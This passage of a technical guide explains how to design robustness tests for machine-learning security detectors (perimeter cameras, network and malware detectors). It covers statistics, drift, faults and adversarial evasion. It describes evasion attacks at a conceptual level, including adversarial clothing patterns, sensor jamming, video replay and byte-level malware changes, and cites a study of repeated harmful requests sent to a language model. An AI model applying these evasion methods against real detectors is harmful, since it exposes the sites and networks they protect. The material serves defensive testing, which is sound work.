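The correlation is hard to know. If the detector catches every variant, the vendor can't estimate it from those results and has to assume a value or use earlier results. The effective number of trials is also only an approximation when misses are rare. For larger suites, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which widen the margin of error according to how similar the results within each group are. In simulations of small clustered tests in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters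 gave intervals of the right width. A simpler option is to pick one variant at random from each of 59 unrelated families.

Clustering also matters when setting the alarm threshold. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) examined thresholds based on 25,028 scores that came from only 500 questions. With a little random noise added, the scores provided about as much information as 800 to 1,300 independent scores. Without the noise, clustering made much less difference, so a vendor should check its own data before assuming either result.

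### Subgroups, worst results and many tests at once

A detector with a good average result can still perform poorly on one subgroup, just as it can still fail in fog. Owotogbe and colleagues say that robustness data should cover the relevant subgroups and operating conditions. For the perimeter detector, these include each stretch of fence, each way of moving and people of different sizes. The NRC's design goal covers anyone weighing at least 35 kilograms, which would include many children.

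Small subgroups need their own confidence limits. If the vendor runs ten trials on each of six stretches of fence and all 60 succeed, it can claim a miss rate below 5% for the mixture as a whole. For any single stretch, the ten successes only show that the miss rate is below 26%.

The report should give the worst result and its number of trials alongside the average. Some bad results will be due to chance. The perimeter matrix has 17 cells for intrusions, and if the detector's true miss rate is 5% in every cell, testing with 20 trials per cell will produce at least one observed miss rate of 15% or more about three times in four. The vendor should therefore retest the worst cell with new trials and report both results, because replacing the first without disclosing it would hide the worst result.

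Testing many cells also raises the chance that a detector passes somewhere by luck, which matters if the vendor may advertise whichever cells pass. A detector that misses 5% in every cell has a better than even chance of passing at least one of the 17. One remedy is to divide the 5% risk of a lucky pass by 17, which raises the requirement from 59 clean trials per cell to 114.

If the detector must pass every cell, luck is less of a danger to the buyer, since a bad cell still has at most a 5% chance of passing. The vendor now carries the risk, because even with 234 trials per cell, a detector with a true miss rate of 2% would pass all 17 cells only about 3% of the time. A detector with a rate of 1% would do so more than 80% of the time. At ten minutes each, the trials would also take over 600 hours. A vendor with a smaller budget could decide in advance to require a full test only in the most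 severe and likely cells, and report the rest with wide confidence limits.

### Randomised and adaptive attacks

Some attack programs make random choices, so the same attack on the same file may succeed on one run and fail on the next. The number of runs can therefore change the result. Suppose an attack on the network detector succeeds in 10% of runs. If every malicious file has the same 10% chance of evading detection on each run, an attacker who runs the attack ten times per file will succeed at least once with about 65% of the files. If instead a tenth of the files always evade detection and the rest never do, the attacker will still succeed with only 10% of the files after ten runs.

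The average success rate of a single run cannot distinguish these cases. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect when they sent each of 100 harmful requests to a language model repeatedly. As they made the model's output more random, the average success rate of a single try stayed mostly flat, but the success rates for individual requests varied much more. The vendor should therefore fix the number of runs in advance and report both the average success rate per run and the share of files that evade detection at least once. Repeated runs on one file form a cluster, so they do not count as separate trials.

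An adaptive attacker learns from each attempt, which makes independence an even worse assumption. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a success rate as an estimate of a quantity that depends on the attacker's goals and resources, the definition of success and the way the tester combines repeated attempts. A test team that evades the detector in 30% of its campaigns has therefore not shown that 30% of real attacks will succeed. Real attackers may have less skill or more time. An attacker who finds a method that works can also reuse or sell it, and that method's success rate may be close to 100%.

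Kaur argues that the value of a failed attack depends on whether the same procedure would have beaten a weaker system, so a high success rate does not show that a test is good. Suppose a test team would beat a weak detector in 90% of campaigns and a strong one in 10%. If the team fails to beat a detector, the odds that the detector is weak fall by a factor of nine. A team that would beat either detector in 90% of campaigns has the same success rate against the weak one, but its failure provides no evidence about whether the detector is weak or strong.

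For adaptive attacks, the pass mark should specify how much attacker effort the detector must withstand, such as "no evasion by a team with a copy of the detector, 1,000 queries and two weeks". The vendor can report how much effort each successful evasion took, but should not multiply the success rate by the expected number of attacks to predict losses.

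## Testing faults, poor conditions and change over time

A detector can fail without anyone attacking it. Fog may cover the fence, a switch may drop packets, or a software update may change how every laptop in the company behaves. Tests of such conditions supply most of the evidence for Article 15(4), and they all need a baseline. Tamponi and colleagues assume the tester already knows how the finished system performs under standard conditions, then ask how much deviation is tolerable. For the perimeter detector, that means staging intrusions on a clear night before staging them in fog. The tester should repeat a few clear-night trials afterwards, in case something other than fog, such as a loose cable, affected the results.

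### Grading conditions at the fence

Severity scales should use units that a buyer can compare with site records. Image software settings such as "fog level 3" don't allow this comparison because weather stations don't report them.

| Condition | Severity scale | What a tester can overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | Visibility in metres | The intruder's distance from the camera |
| Rain | Millimetres per hour | Drops that stay on the lens afterwards |
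| Glare | Angle between the light and the camera's line of sight | Headlights of the patrol car |
| Night | Light level at the fence | Warm nights, when people stand out less on thermal cameras |
| Dirt | Share of the lens covered | A small patch that hides the fence line |
| Camera displacement | Degrees from the installed direction | One degree shifts the view by 1.7 metres at a distance of 100 metres |
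| Radar dropout | Longest gap in seconds | An average loss rate that hides long gaps |
| Animals | Number per hour, by size | A person walking close to a deer |
| Loss of one sensor | Which sensor, and for how long | A frozen camera that keeps sending its last picture |

For fog, visibility alone is not enough. Meteorologists define it, roughly, as the distance over which a beam of light loses 95% of its strength. In daylight, a person's contrast with the background falls at about the same rate:

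remaining contrast = 0.05^(distance ÷ visibility)

In fog with 100 metres' visibility, a person 50 metres from the camera keeps 22% of their contrast. At the same distance, they keep 5% when visibility is 50 metres and only 0.25% when it is 25 metres. But a person 10 metres from the camera keeps 30% even in the thickest of these fogs. A vendor could therefore pass a fog test by staging every intrusion close to a camera, so the test plan should specify how far away the intruders must be.

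The formula does not apply to thermal cameras or radar, which use longer wavelengths. If a vendor adds artificial fog to recorded daylight video but leaves the thermal video and radar data untouched, the detector still has two sensors unaffected by fog, and the test will overstate its performance. Artificial fog is useful for finding roughly where performance starts to fall. Staged intrusions on a few real foggy nights can then show whether the simulation was close.

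### Finding the breakdown point

The breakdown point is the mildest severity at which the detector, with its threshold unchanged, no longer meets its pass marks for misses and false alarms. The tester can find it with a coarse search followed by a finer one. Suppose the perimeter detector is tested with 20 intruders at each visibility level, and misses none at 200 metres, one at 100 metres, one at 50 metres and 12 at 25 metres. Misses rise sharply between 50 and 25 metres, so the next trials should be at 40 and 30 metres.

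Twenty trials per step are enough to find where detection collapses, but not to show that the miss rate is below 5%, which takes at least 59 trials without a miss. The vendor should choose the visibility it wants to claim and run a full set of new trials there, because reusing the search trials would favour whichever step happened to go well. The claimed limit should also leave a margin. If the detector passes at 45 metres and collapses at 40, a limit of 45 relies on the guard knowing the visibility to within a few metres.

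The search assumes that performance gets steadily worse, which may not hold for a detector that switches from cameras to radar in dense fog. A few trials on the milder side of the apparent breakdown point will reveal any dip before the switch. Running the steps in both directions also helps, because some software adapts to its background and performs differently when fog is clearing than when it is forming.

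Testers can vary how long a sensor stays dead or frozen, but not how severe the fault is. If the radar drops out for one second, tracking software can usually estimate where a walking person has gone. After ten seconds, the software may abandon the track and start again, which delays the alarm. Testing gaps of 1, 3, 10 and 30 seconds would show at what length this happens.

### Timing fallback and recovery

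Buscemi and colleagues classify fault injection as a test, but backup components and human fallback as "controls", a category that covers design, documentation and procedures. A provider could satisfy these controls with a diagram of a spare server and a page of instructions for the guard. These documents would not show how long the fence goes unwatched after a failure, so a test suite for a security detector should time both the switch to the spare server and the guard's takeover.

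Suppose the tester stops the perimeter detection software at two in the morning without warning the guard:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | Detection stops |
| 0:06 | The control room screen reports the fault |
| 0:40 | The guard starts watching the live video |
| 20:00 | The tester restarts the software |
| 20:15 | The screen reports that the detector is online |
| 23:00 | The miss rate returns to its clear-night level |

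Nobody watches the fence for the first 40 seconds, long enough for someone to walk about 56 metres. The second gap is longer and harder to notice. From 20:15 the screen shows a working detector, but the software is still relearning what the empty site looks like. If a guard trusts the screen and stops watching the video, the site is poorly protected for nearly three minutes. Testers would find this gap only by staging intrusions during the recovery. The vendor could fix it by delaying the "online" message.

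The tester should measure the fallback's miss rate separately. A guard who has just received a fault report will watch the video closely, so intrusions staged in the first minute will make the miss rate look lower than it is. The tester should stage some intrusions after an hour, repeat the exercise on different shifts, and report the slowest response along with the typical one.

Intermittent faults can be worse than complete ones. If a camera fails for five seconds in every twenty and the software waits ten seconds before declaring a fault, the fallback never starts and the camera's view goes unmonitored a quarter of the time.

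### Faults and load on the network

The network detector needs the same kind of scales.

| Condition | Severity scale | What to measure besides misses |
|---|---|---|
| Packet loss | Share of packets lost, and longest run of losses | Whether the screen reports the loss |
| Missing fields | Which fields, and in what share of records | Change in false alarms |
| Encrypted traffic | Share of connections with unreadable contents | Which attack types disappear |
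| Clock errors | Seconds between the clocks of two data sources | Alarms with the wrong time or order |
| Bursts of load | Multiple of the rated traffic, and duration | Alarm delay and recovery time |
| Software updates | Share of machines updated | False alarms per day |

The pattern of packet loss matters as much as the rate. If 1% of packets are lost at random, a connection of 100 packets has only a 37% chance of arriving complete (0.99¹⁰⁰). This barely affects a detector that counts packets, but one that reassembles whole files may miss most of them. If the same 1% is lost in one unbroken run each hour, the detector receives no packets for 36 seconds and works normally the rest of the time. The suite should include both patterns.

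Missing fields are dangerous when software fills the gaps with a valid value. Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, used one dataset that did not record TCP flags, which show when a connection opens and closes. They disclosed the gap and filled it with zeros. But zero also means a flag is absent, so a model cannot distinguish "no flag" from "no information". A test can blank one field at a time in recorded traffic and check whether the detector reports the missing data or silently changes its scores.

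The tester can simulate encryption by removing the packet contents from recorded attacks and keeping the packets' sizes and times. This shows which detections depend on readable contents, but it is an approximation because real encryption also changes packet sizes.

Clock errors tend to cause abrupt failures. Suppose the detector links a login to a suspicious connection if the two occur within five seconds. A clock error of four seconds may do little harm, but one of six seconds could break every link. The useful tests use clock errors just below and just above the limit.

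Short load tests can miss packet loss. If a detector can process 10 gigabits per second and hold a backlog of 60 gigabits in memory, a burst at 12 gigabits per second takes 30 seconds to fill the memory, so a 20-second test would show no loss. After 30 seconds, the detector drops a sixth of the traffic, and its alarms arrive six seconds late. If traffic then falls to 6 gigabits per second, the backlog takes 15 seconds to clear. The tester should stage attacks before, during and after the burst, and hold the load until the backlog stops growing or the detector starts dropping packets.

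Software updates change what normal traffic looks like. The vendor can record traffic during a real rollout and replay it with 1%, 10% and then all of the machines updated. The false-alarm rate will probably rise, and an analyst will probably write a rule to silence the new alarms. The tester should then rerun the attack cases with that rule in place, because it may also silence alarms about attacks.

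### Testing on later periods

Attacks and normal activity also change gradually, which researchers call drift. A held-out sample drawn at random from the same years as the training data can't measure it. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, showed how much this matters for Android malware detectors, using 129,000 apps from three years. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in an extended version of *TESSERACT*, repeated the work on 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. Their method has five main steps:

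1. Sort the data by date and train only on the earliest part, in this case 2014. Every training example must be older than every test example.
2. Divide the later data into periods, such as months, each with enough examples to give a meaningful result.
3. Take the malicious and harmless examples in each period from the same dates. Otherwise the model may learn to tell old apps from new ones instead of harmful from harmless.
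4. Keep the share of attacks in the test data realistic. Kan and colleagues used about 10% malware, based on estimates for Android.
5. Test the unchanged detector on each period in turn and plot the results against its age.

They mainly report the F1 score, which combines recall (the share of attacks caught) with precision (the share of alarms that are real):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

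To compare detectors, they average the curve over *N* periods, a measure they call area under time:

AUT = [1 ÷ (*N* − 1)] × Σ (F1ₖ + F1ₖ₊₁) ÷ 2, summed from *k* = 1 to *N* − 1

Drebin, a well-known detector that examines an app's permissions and code, scored 0.85 when training and test data came from all five years. In the time-ordered test, it averaged 0.50 over four years, with 0.72 in the first year, 0.51 in the second and 0.39 in each of the last two. A neural network using the same information averaged 0.49.

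Testing with a realistic share of attacks matters just as much, because precision depends on that share. One version of the Drebin detector had a precision of 0.39 when malware made up 10% of the test apps and 0.80 when it made up 90%. The detector and its training data were the same in both tests.

AUT averages performance over time, so it can hide a collapse. A detector that scores 0.9 for two years and 0.1 for the next two gets about the same AUT as one that scores 0.5 throughout. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) criticise AUT for giving a month with few samples as much weight as a month with many, and they weight each period by its number of files instead. This reduces the effect of noisy months but gives most weight to whichever months the collectors happened to cover best. An operator needs protection every month, so the full curve and the worst period are more useful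 than either average.

Several newer benchmarks apply time-ordered tests to larger collections. Ponte and colleagues trained 30 Windows malware detectors on files from 2017 or earlier and tested them on files from 2019 to 2022. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) used just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) analysed 858,859 Android apps by reading their code, running them and mapping how their functions call each other. The table gives F1 scores.

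| Study | Detector | Same period as training | Later periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kan and colleagues | Drebin | 0.85 | 0.72 in the first year, 0.39 in the fourth |
| Ponte and colleagues | EmberGBDT (decision trees) | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Ponte and colleagues | MalConv (neural network) | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Haque and colleagues | LightGBM (decision trees) | 0.97 | 0.59, then 0.47 |
| Kamol and colleagues | LightGBM, code only | 0.92 | 0.40, then 0.36 |

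A buyer who saw only the same-period scores would find the two detectors from *EXE-Bench* equally good. Their results on newer files may exaggerate the effect of age, because those files came from a different collection. Ponte and colleagues dated the files by their internal timestamps. Malware authors can forge these, but the available submission records were even less reliable.

The error rates in *LAMDA* are the most worrying result for operators. LightGBM's miss rate rose from under 2% to 51% and then 64%, while its false-alarm rate fell from 2.7% to 1.3%. An analyst would have seen few alerts from a detector that appeared to work well. Performance dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, partly recovered, then dropped sharply again between 2023 and 2024, so extrapolating linearly from the first few months would be a poor way to decide when to retest.

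In *McNdroid*, combining all three kinds of analysis raised LightGBM's score from 0.36 to 0.48 in the latest period but did not help in the period before it. The gain may be overstated, because Kamol and colleagues report the best combination for each period, while a vendor would have to choose one before seeing the results.

A detector's performance can also decay slowly. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on 52 weeks of files, most of them Windows programs, and tested it on the next 12 weeks. It still caught 94% of malware at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Its score on a summary of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, was 0.997 overall, 0.90 on malware families absent from the training data, and 0.57 on files that every antivirus product in a large scanning service had initially missed.

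Those three scores are not directly comparable. Malware made up half of the ordinary test set but less than 1% of the new-family set, and a smaller share of malware lowers the score even if the error rates stay the same. The initially missed files made up about 2% of their set, a larger share than the new families had, but still scored far lower, so they must be much harder to detect.

Network detectors also become less reliable over time. Some malware generates thousands of domain names to find its operator's server. *DRIFT* (2026) tested three detectors of such names on data up to 2025, and their miss rates rose sharply as the time between training and testing increased.

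A vendor needs dated data to run these tests. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that a single snapshot cannot show drift, however the researcher splits it. The perimeter vendor also has to separate the effects of age from those of season. A detector trained in summer may do badly in December because of snow and long nights, then recover in June without any change to its software. Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier avoids this confusion but requires two years of recordings.

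### Testing at other sites

A detector may also fail because it is used in a new setting. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) compared three increasingly difficult ways of splitting public network data into training and test sets. When both sets contained connections from the same attack campaigns, the best F1 score on one dataset was 0.997. When Campos put each campaign entirely in one set or the other, the best score fell to 0.596. On a corrected version of the dataset, that score was 0.949, so flaws in the original data probably explain much of the drop.

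Campos then trained detectors on this 2017 dataset and tested them on its 2018 successor, which has similar attacks but a different network layout. The detectors caught between 24% and 68% of attacks. Those trained on the 2018 dataset and tested on the 2017 one caught between 30% and 63%.

Unfamiliar campaigns seem to have mattered more than the unfamiliar network for the detector that caught 68%, which used a method called random forest. A random forest trained on the 2018 network itself caught at most 69% of attacks from campaigns it had not seen. Another method, XGBoost, did lose a lot from the move, catching 24% instead of up to 43%. A cross-site test should therefore include a comparison with unseen campaigns at the home site.

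Hakim and colleagues found a larger drop in performance on industrial networks. They trained four small models on one network and tested them on two others with realistic shares of attacks. F1 fell from 0.97 on the training network to between 0.18 and 0.28 on one test network and between 0.09 and 0.13 on the other.

On the second network, the decision tree still caught 98% of attacks, but only 7% of its alarms were real, about the same as the share of attacks in the traffic. The published accuracy implies that it raised an alarm on roughly 99% of harmless records.

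The cause was partly a shortcut. The decision tree relied heavily on records with no destination port, the number that directs traffic to a particular program. These made up 40.5% of attack traffic on the home network but less than 0.5% on the other two. Hakim and colleagues had already replaced exact port numbers with broad categories to prevent such shortcuts, but the models learned to rely on the categories instead. The vendor of the network detector can run the same check by listing the inputs that most affect the detector's scores and comparing how common they are at each customer.

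Different networks often record different data, which complicates comparison. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) could use only the seven fields that its two datasets shared. One model caught 5.4% of attacks on the new network, but the missing fields may account for some of the losses in that study. The remedy is to retest at the home site with the same reduced fields. Hakim and colleagues did this, and their models still scored 0.97 at home, so the missing fields alone do not explain the drop in performance on other networks.

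For the perimeter detector, the vendor can train on recordings from all but one of its sites, test on the remaining site, and repeat until it has tested on every site. The number of sites limits what this can show. If the detector passes at all six of a vendor's sites, it could still fail at up to 39% of similar sites (at 95% confidence), however many intruders the vendor staged at each one. Each new substation will therefore probably need a short acceptance test.

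### Rejection and retraining

A detector can respond to change by setting aside inputs it cannot classify or by learning from new examples. Each response can fail and needs its own test, although vendors often present both as solutions to drift.

To test rejection, the vendor withholds one type of input from training, such as a malware family or people on electric scooters, and measures how often the detector flags it as unfamiliar. It also measures how often the detector flags ordinary inputs as unfamiliar. An app store can hold a suspicious app for a week, but a guard has to respond to an intruder at once. The perimeter vendor therefore has to count each rejected event as an alarm if it goes to the guard immediately, and as a miss if it does not.

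Kan and colleagues compared rejection with several amounts of retraining. In the retraining tests, they labelled the apps that the detector was least sure about each month and added them to the training data. These are the results for Drebin over four years:

| Response | Apps labelled | Apps set aside | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Set aside doubtful apps | 0 | 29,391 | 0.54 |
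| Label 1% each month | 1,993 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Label 5% each month | 10,052 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Label 25% each month | 50,355 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Label everything | 201,490 | 0 | 0.79 |

Labelling 1% of the apps, about 42 a month, achieved nearly half of the possible improvement. Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 items a day by hand, so this would take less than a day each month. Checking all the apps that Drebin set aside would take more than 360 working days over the four years, for a smaller benefit. Rejection worked better with the neural network, raising the average over the first two years to 0.78, compared with 0.66 for labelling 1%.

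These figures assume that correct labels are available every month. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce and colleagues waited at least 90 days before settling on a label, because antivirus products often recognise new malware late. A realistic retraining test should impose a similar delay and use only the labels that existed at the time.

More labelled examples do not always improve a detector. When Hakim and colleagues gave their models labelled examples from one of the new networks, the decision tree barely improved until it had 14,805 of them, and then its F1 score rose from 0.17 to 0.64. One neural network reached 0.59 with 2,961 examples but fell to 0.43 with 14,805, and another never improved. A vendor that promises to adapt its detector to a customer's site should therefore show how its own model's performance changes with the number of labelled examples.

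Regular updating may only postpone the decline. *MARD* (2026) tested CL-Malware, an Android detector that updates itself partly with pseudo-labels, its own predictions treated as correct. Its F1 score stayed at about 90% from 2017 to 2019 but fell to 71% in 2021. *Moirae* (2026) reports an accuracy of 61.5% for the same detector in 2021, ten points below the accuracy in *MARD*, so the size of the decline depends heavily on the test set-up.

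*Moirae* proposes a system of AI agents that needs no malware training of its own and kept its accuracy between about 87% and 92% from 2017 to 2021. That comparison may not be fair, because if the general-purpose model behind the agents is newer than the test apps, its training text could include published analyses of the same malware. A time-ordered test requires training data to predate the test data. Even with this possible advantage, the system missed about 23% of malicious apps in 2021.

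### Drift alarms and feedback loops

Many operators also monitor for drift by comparing recent inputs with the training data. The vendor can test such a monitor by introducing a known change and measuring how long the warning takes, then counting false warnings during a stable period. A company-wide software update should trigger the monitor quickly, but new attacks usually won't because they make up so little of the traffic. If 100 of 10 million daily connections are malicious, all 100 could change completely without visibly affecting overall traffic. Replaying recent known attacks through the detector is a better test of whether it still catches them.

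A detector that retrains on its own alarms also risks the feedback loop that Article 15(4) covers, because missed attacks enter its training data as harmless traffic. An attacker could exploit this by tampering with the training data, but it can happen without one. The vendor can test for it with three copies of the detector and a year of recorded traffic containing known attacks:

- The first copy retrains each month on its reviewed alarms and treats everything else as harmless.
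- The second retrains on the same traffic with correct labels.
- The third never retrains.

After each simulated month, all three copies are tested on the same separate set of attacks. If the first copy performs worse than the second, its incomplete labels are hurting its performance. If it also performs worse than the third, the company would be better off not retraining. The test set should include both old and new attacks, because retraining can make a model miss attacks it used to detect.

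Reviewing a random sample of the traffic that raised no alarm is unlikely to break the loop, because it rarely finds a missed attack. If the detector misses five attacks among 10 million connections each day, an analyst who checks 10,000 random connections a day will find one about every 200 days. Staging attacks with known labels takes far less work. For the perimeter detector, an employee can crawl along the fence once a week, and the vendor can add the clip to the training data as an intrusion whether or not it raised an alarm. Those clips should stay out of the test set.

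## Testing against deliberate attack

An attacker who fails can change method and try again, whereas natural conditions such as fog do not adapt to the detector. Tests of the attacks listed in Article 15(5) therefore need a description of the attacker as well as a severity scale. Most published tests concern evasion, in which the attacker alters an input so that the detector misses it. Poisoning, model extraction and alarm flooding need separate tests because they target, respectively, the training data, the secrecy of the model and the people who read the alarms.

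### Feature tables and attacks that still work

Most detectors turn each input into a row of numbers, called features. For a network connection, these might include its duration and the number of bytes sent. The easiest evasion test changes numbers in the row and checks whether the detector's score falls below the threshold. A real attacker can change those numbers only by changing the traffic itself, and the altered traffic must still carry out the attack.

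Many altered rows describe traffic that could not exist. One botnet dataset records total bytes, connections and bytes per connection, so total bytes must equal connections multiplied by bytes per connection. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, checked a standard attack called projected gradient descent (PGD) against rules of this kind, and none of the rows it altered obeyed them. The attack in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) moves each malicious connection towards the average harmless one. At full strength, malicious connections of every type end up with the same values in the features that the test may change.

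*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets out four constraints that the designer of a realistic attack should define in advance. The paper is mainly about software, but the constraints also apply to a person approaching a fence.

| Constraint | For a file or network traffic | For an intruder at the fence |
|---|---|---|
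| Available changes | Which parts can the attacker add, remove or edit? | What can the intruder wear or carry? |
| Preserved function | Does the malware still do its harm? | Can the intruder still climb the fence? |
| Plausibility | Would it look normal to an analyst? | Would the clip look harmless to the guard? |
| Surviving preprocessing | Does the change survive the removal of unused code? | Does the effect survive distance and video compression? |

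Meeting these constraints has side effects. To give malware a feature typical of harmless apps, an attacker may have to add code, and that code needs other code to run. If *x* is the original row, *δ* the intended change and *η* the side effects, the detector receives

φ(*z′*) = *x* + *δ* + *η*

where *z′* is the altered file and φ is the step that turns files into rows. The side effects can move the score in either direction, and the attacker usually can't calculate them in advance.

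Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a working attack can exist only if some permitted change to the row would also evade the detector. Such a change does not guarantee a working attack, because the attacker may have no way to produce the changed row. *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks* (2025) makes the stronger claim that testing the features also tests robustness to attacks on real traffic, because every change to traffic ends up as a change to features. That would follow if the test searched every possible row. Most tests search only small changes, while a working attack may make a large one, such as adding megabytes of harmless content to a program. A feature test can therefore overstate the danger by counting rows that an attacker cannot produce, or understate it by missing large changes.

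*Q-MALDetect* (2026), which tested an experimental malware detector, shows that testing only attacks on features can be misleading. The strongest attack on features succeeded 78.7% of the time, while two attacks on program files succeeded 32.9% and 29.8% of the time. The attacks differed in other ways too, so these figures can't be used as a general rule for converting one success rate into the other. More worryingly, one defence lowered the success rate of the feature attacks but raised that of the file attacks. A vendor who tested only feature attacks would have adopted a defence that made the product more vulnerable to file attacks.

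Realistic attacks can still evade detectors. Pierazzi and colleagues used 170,000 Android apps to show that an attacker could automatically produce working malware that evaded both Drebin, which Kan and colleagues later tested for drift, and a hardened version of it. Producing each malicious app took a few minutes on average. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) describes an attack by Tan and colleagues that alters only outgoing packets, as a real intruder would have to, and evades most of the tested classifiers at least 64.2% of the time.

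The benefit of training on unrealistic examples seems to depend on the domain. Dyrmishi and colleagues trained detectors on such examples and then ran realistic attacks against them. On one botnet dataset, the realistic attack always beat the original detector but never beat the retrained one. (This "realistic" attack still changed feature rows, though only in ways the rules allowed.) For a classifier of offensive tweets, training on unrealistic examples raised the share of realistic attacks it resisted from 12% to only 19%, compared with 43% after training on realistic examples. For Windows malware, the unrealistic examples gave no useful protection.

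Feature tests are faster than realistic attacks, which took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long per example. A sensible compromise is to run feature tests on thousands of cases and then try to build working versions of a sample. Suppose a tester finds 100 evasive rows for the network detector. No tool can produce matching traffic for 60 of them. Another 25 yield working traffic that the detector catches, and 15 yield working traffic that it misses. The working success rate is 15%, but the report should also include the 60, because better tools might produce matching traffic for some of them.

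### Physical attacks on cameras and other sensors

Pasting a pattern onto a recorded video of an intruder is the camera equivalent of editing a feature row. A printed pattern, by contrast, has to work despite folds in the cloth, poor light, distance and video compression, and the thermal camera and radar may not register it. In a hypothetical test, a pattern might make the camera software miss the intruder in 80% of edited clips and 30% of staged walks in a real garment, while the complete perimeter detector misses the intruder in 2% of staged walks. Only the last figure is the product's miss rate under this attack, but the other two help engineers identify which component failed.

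The tester should also score whole approaches to the fence, not single video frames, because the same frame-by-frame result can correspond to very different escape rates. Suppose the detector makes one decision a second and the pattern fools it 90% of the time. If the decisions are independent, an intruder walking for 30 seconds escapes detection only 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). If the pattern instead works throughout nine walks in ten and fails throughout the tenth, the intruder escapes 90% of the time. The same people should also make the walk in ordinary clothes on the same night, to separate the effect of the pattern from that of the weather.

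An intruder may instead interfere with the sensors by dazzling a camera, jamming the radar or replacing live video with a recording. The vendor can feed saturated images, radar noise or old video into the software to test the effects without building attack equipment. The test should measure whether the system reports a fault, how long the report takes and what the guard does next. A replayed recording needs its own test because a check for frozen pictures will not catch it. Transmitting a real jamming signal is generally illegal, so any test that requires one should take place in a shielded laboratory with the regulator's permission.

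These tests show how the detector responds to the interference the tester simulated. They give little reason to expect it to notice a subtler signal that shifts a radar track by twenty metres, so the vendor should test the detector on false positions as well as lost ones.

### Four levels of attacker strength

The tester has to decide how much help the simulated attacker gets.

| Attacker | What the tester does | What a pass supports |
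|---|---|---|
| Fixed known samples | Replays stored attacks unchanged | The detector catches those attacks |
| Transferred attacks | Develops attacks against another model, then tries them on the detector | It resists attackers with similar substitute models |
| Limited queries | Lets the attack program learn from the detector's responses, up to a fixed number | It resists that method with that feedback and number of tries |
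| Full knowledge with adaptation | Gives a skilled team the detector and details of its defences | That team failed within the stated time and budget |

Passing these tests does not prove that no attack exists. A stored collection of samples is still useful for checking that an update has not broken anything, but a vendor can pass a test on it by adding the same samples to the training data.

Attacks on Magika, a model Gmail used to identify attachments and send each one to a suitable malware scanner, show how much the attacker's knowledge matters. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) had full knowledge of the model because Google had published it. By changing 13 bytes of a file, they made Magika misidentify it 90% of the time. When they instead developed attacks on one separately trained substitute and transferred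 them to Magika, changing 10 bytes worked only 35% of the time. Using more substitutes brought the success rate close to that of a direct attack. If a vendor tested with only one substitute and reported that 65% of attacks failed, that figure would mainly reflect the tester's limited effort.

Google has since deployed a defended model, which a well-resourced attacker changing 50 bytes fooled only 20% of the time. These percentages measure how often attacks fooled Magika, not how often malware reached an inbox. Nasr and colleagues did get a malicious PDF through Gmail, but that demonstration does not give a success rate for the whole system.

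For attacks with limited queries, Ponte and colleagues provide the broadest comparison. They altered 5,000 Windows malware programs in ways that kept them working, with at most 500 queries per attack, and scored the same 30 detectors that they had tested on later files. The robustness score is the area under a curve of detection rate against the number of changed bytes, scaled from 0 to 1. Here are four of the results:

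| Detector | F1 on unaltered files | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| EmberGBDT | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| BBDnn | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| ResNet18 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

ResNet18, which treats a program as an image, failed against even the weakest attacks. BBDnn may have scored high partly because the attacks were poorly matched to it. It reads only the first 100 kilobytes of a file, so it may have missed much of the content the attacks inserted, as Ponte and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker who knew about this limit would adapt, so only a test that gives the attacker full knowledge of the detector could settle whether BBDnn is robust.

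Some of the other detectors had mathematical guarantees against small changes. They were too slow to attack directly, so Ponte and colleagues tested them only with attacks developed against other models. Even on this easier test, the versions of BBDnn with guarantees scored between 0.45 and 0.62, well below the plain version. The guarantees did not cover the large insertions used in the test.

*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) assumes that a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge must also withstand weaker ones. This is true of the best possible attack, but the attack a tester runs may fail for technical reasons, so tests with weaker attackers are also worth running. If an attacker with less knowledge does better, something is wrong with the full-knowledge attack.

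The earlier descriptions of attackers help the vendor choose how much knowledge a test should assume. The saboteur and the ransomware group both have a copy of the product to experiment on, so for them the vendor needs a test that assumes full knowledge. Keeping the model secret may slow them down, but secrecy is a poor basis for a robustness claim about a product that anyone can buy.

At every level, the tester must measure false alarms as well as misses. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* mixes 15,000 altered attack connections with 15,000 untouched harmless ones, because false alarms can't occur in a test set of attacks alone. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a malware detection competition that excluded any entry with a false-alarm rate above 1% before scoring its robustness. The competition also scored attacks on feature rows separately from attacks on real apps. A test report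 should do the same.

### Whether cheap attacks are enough

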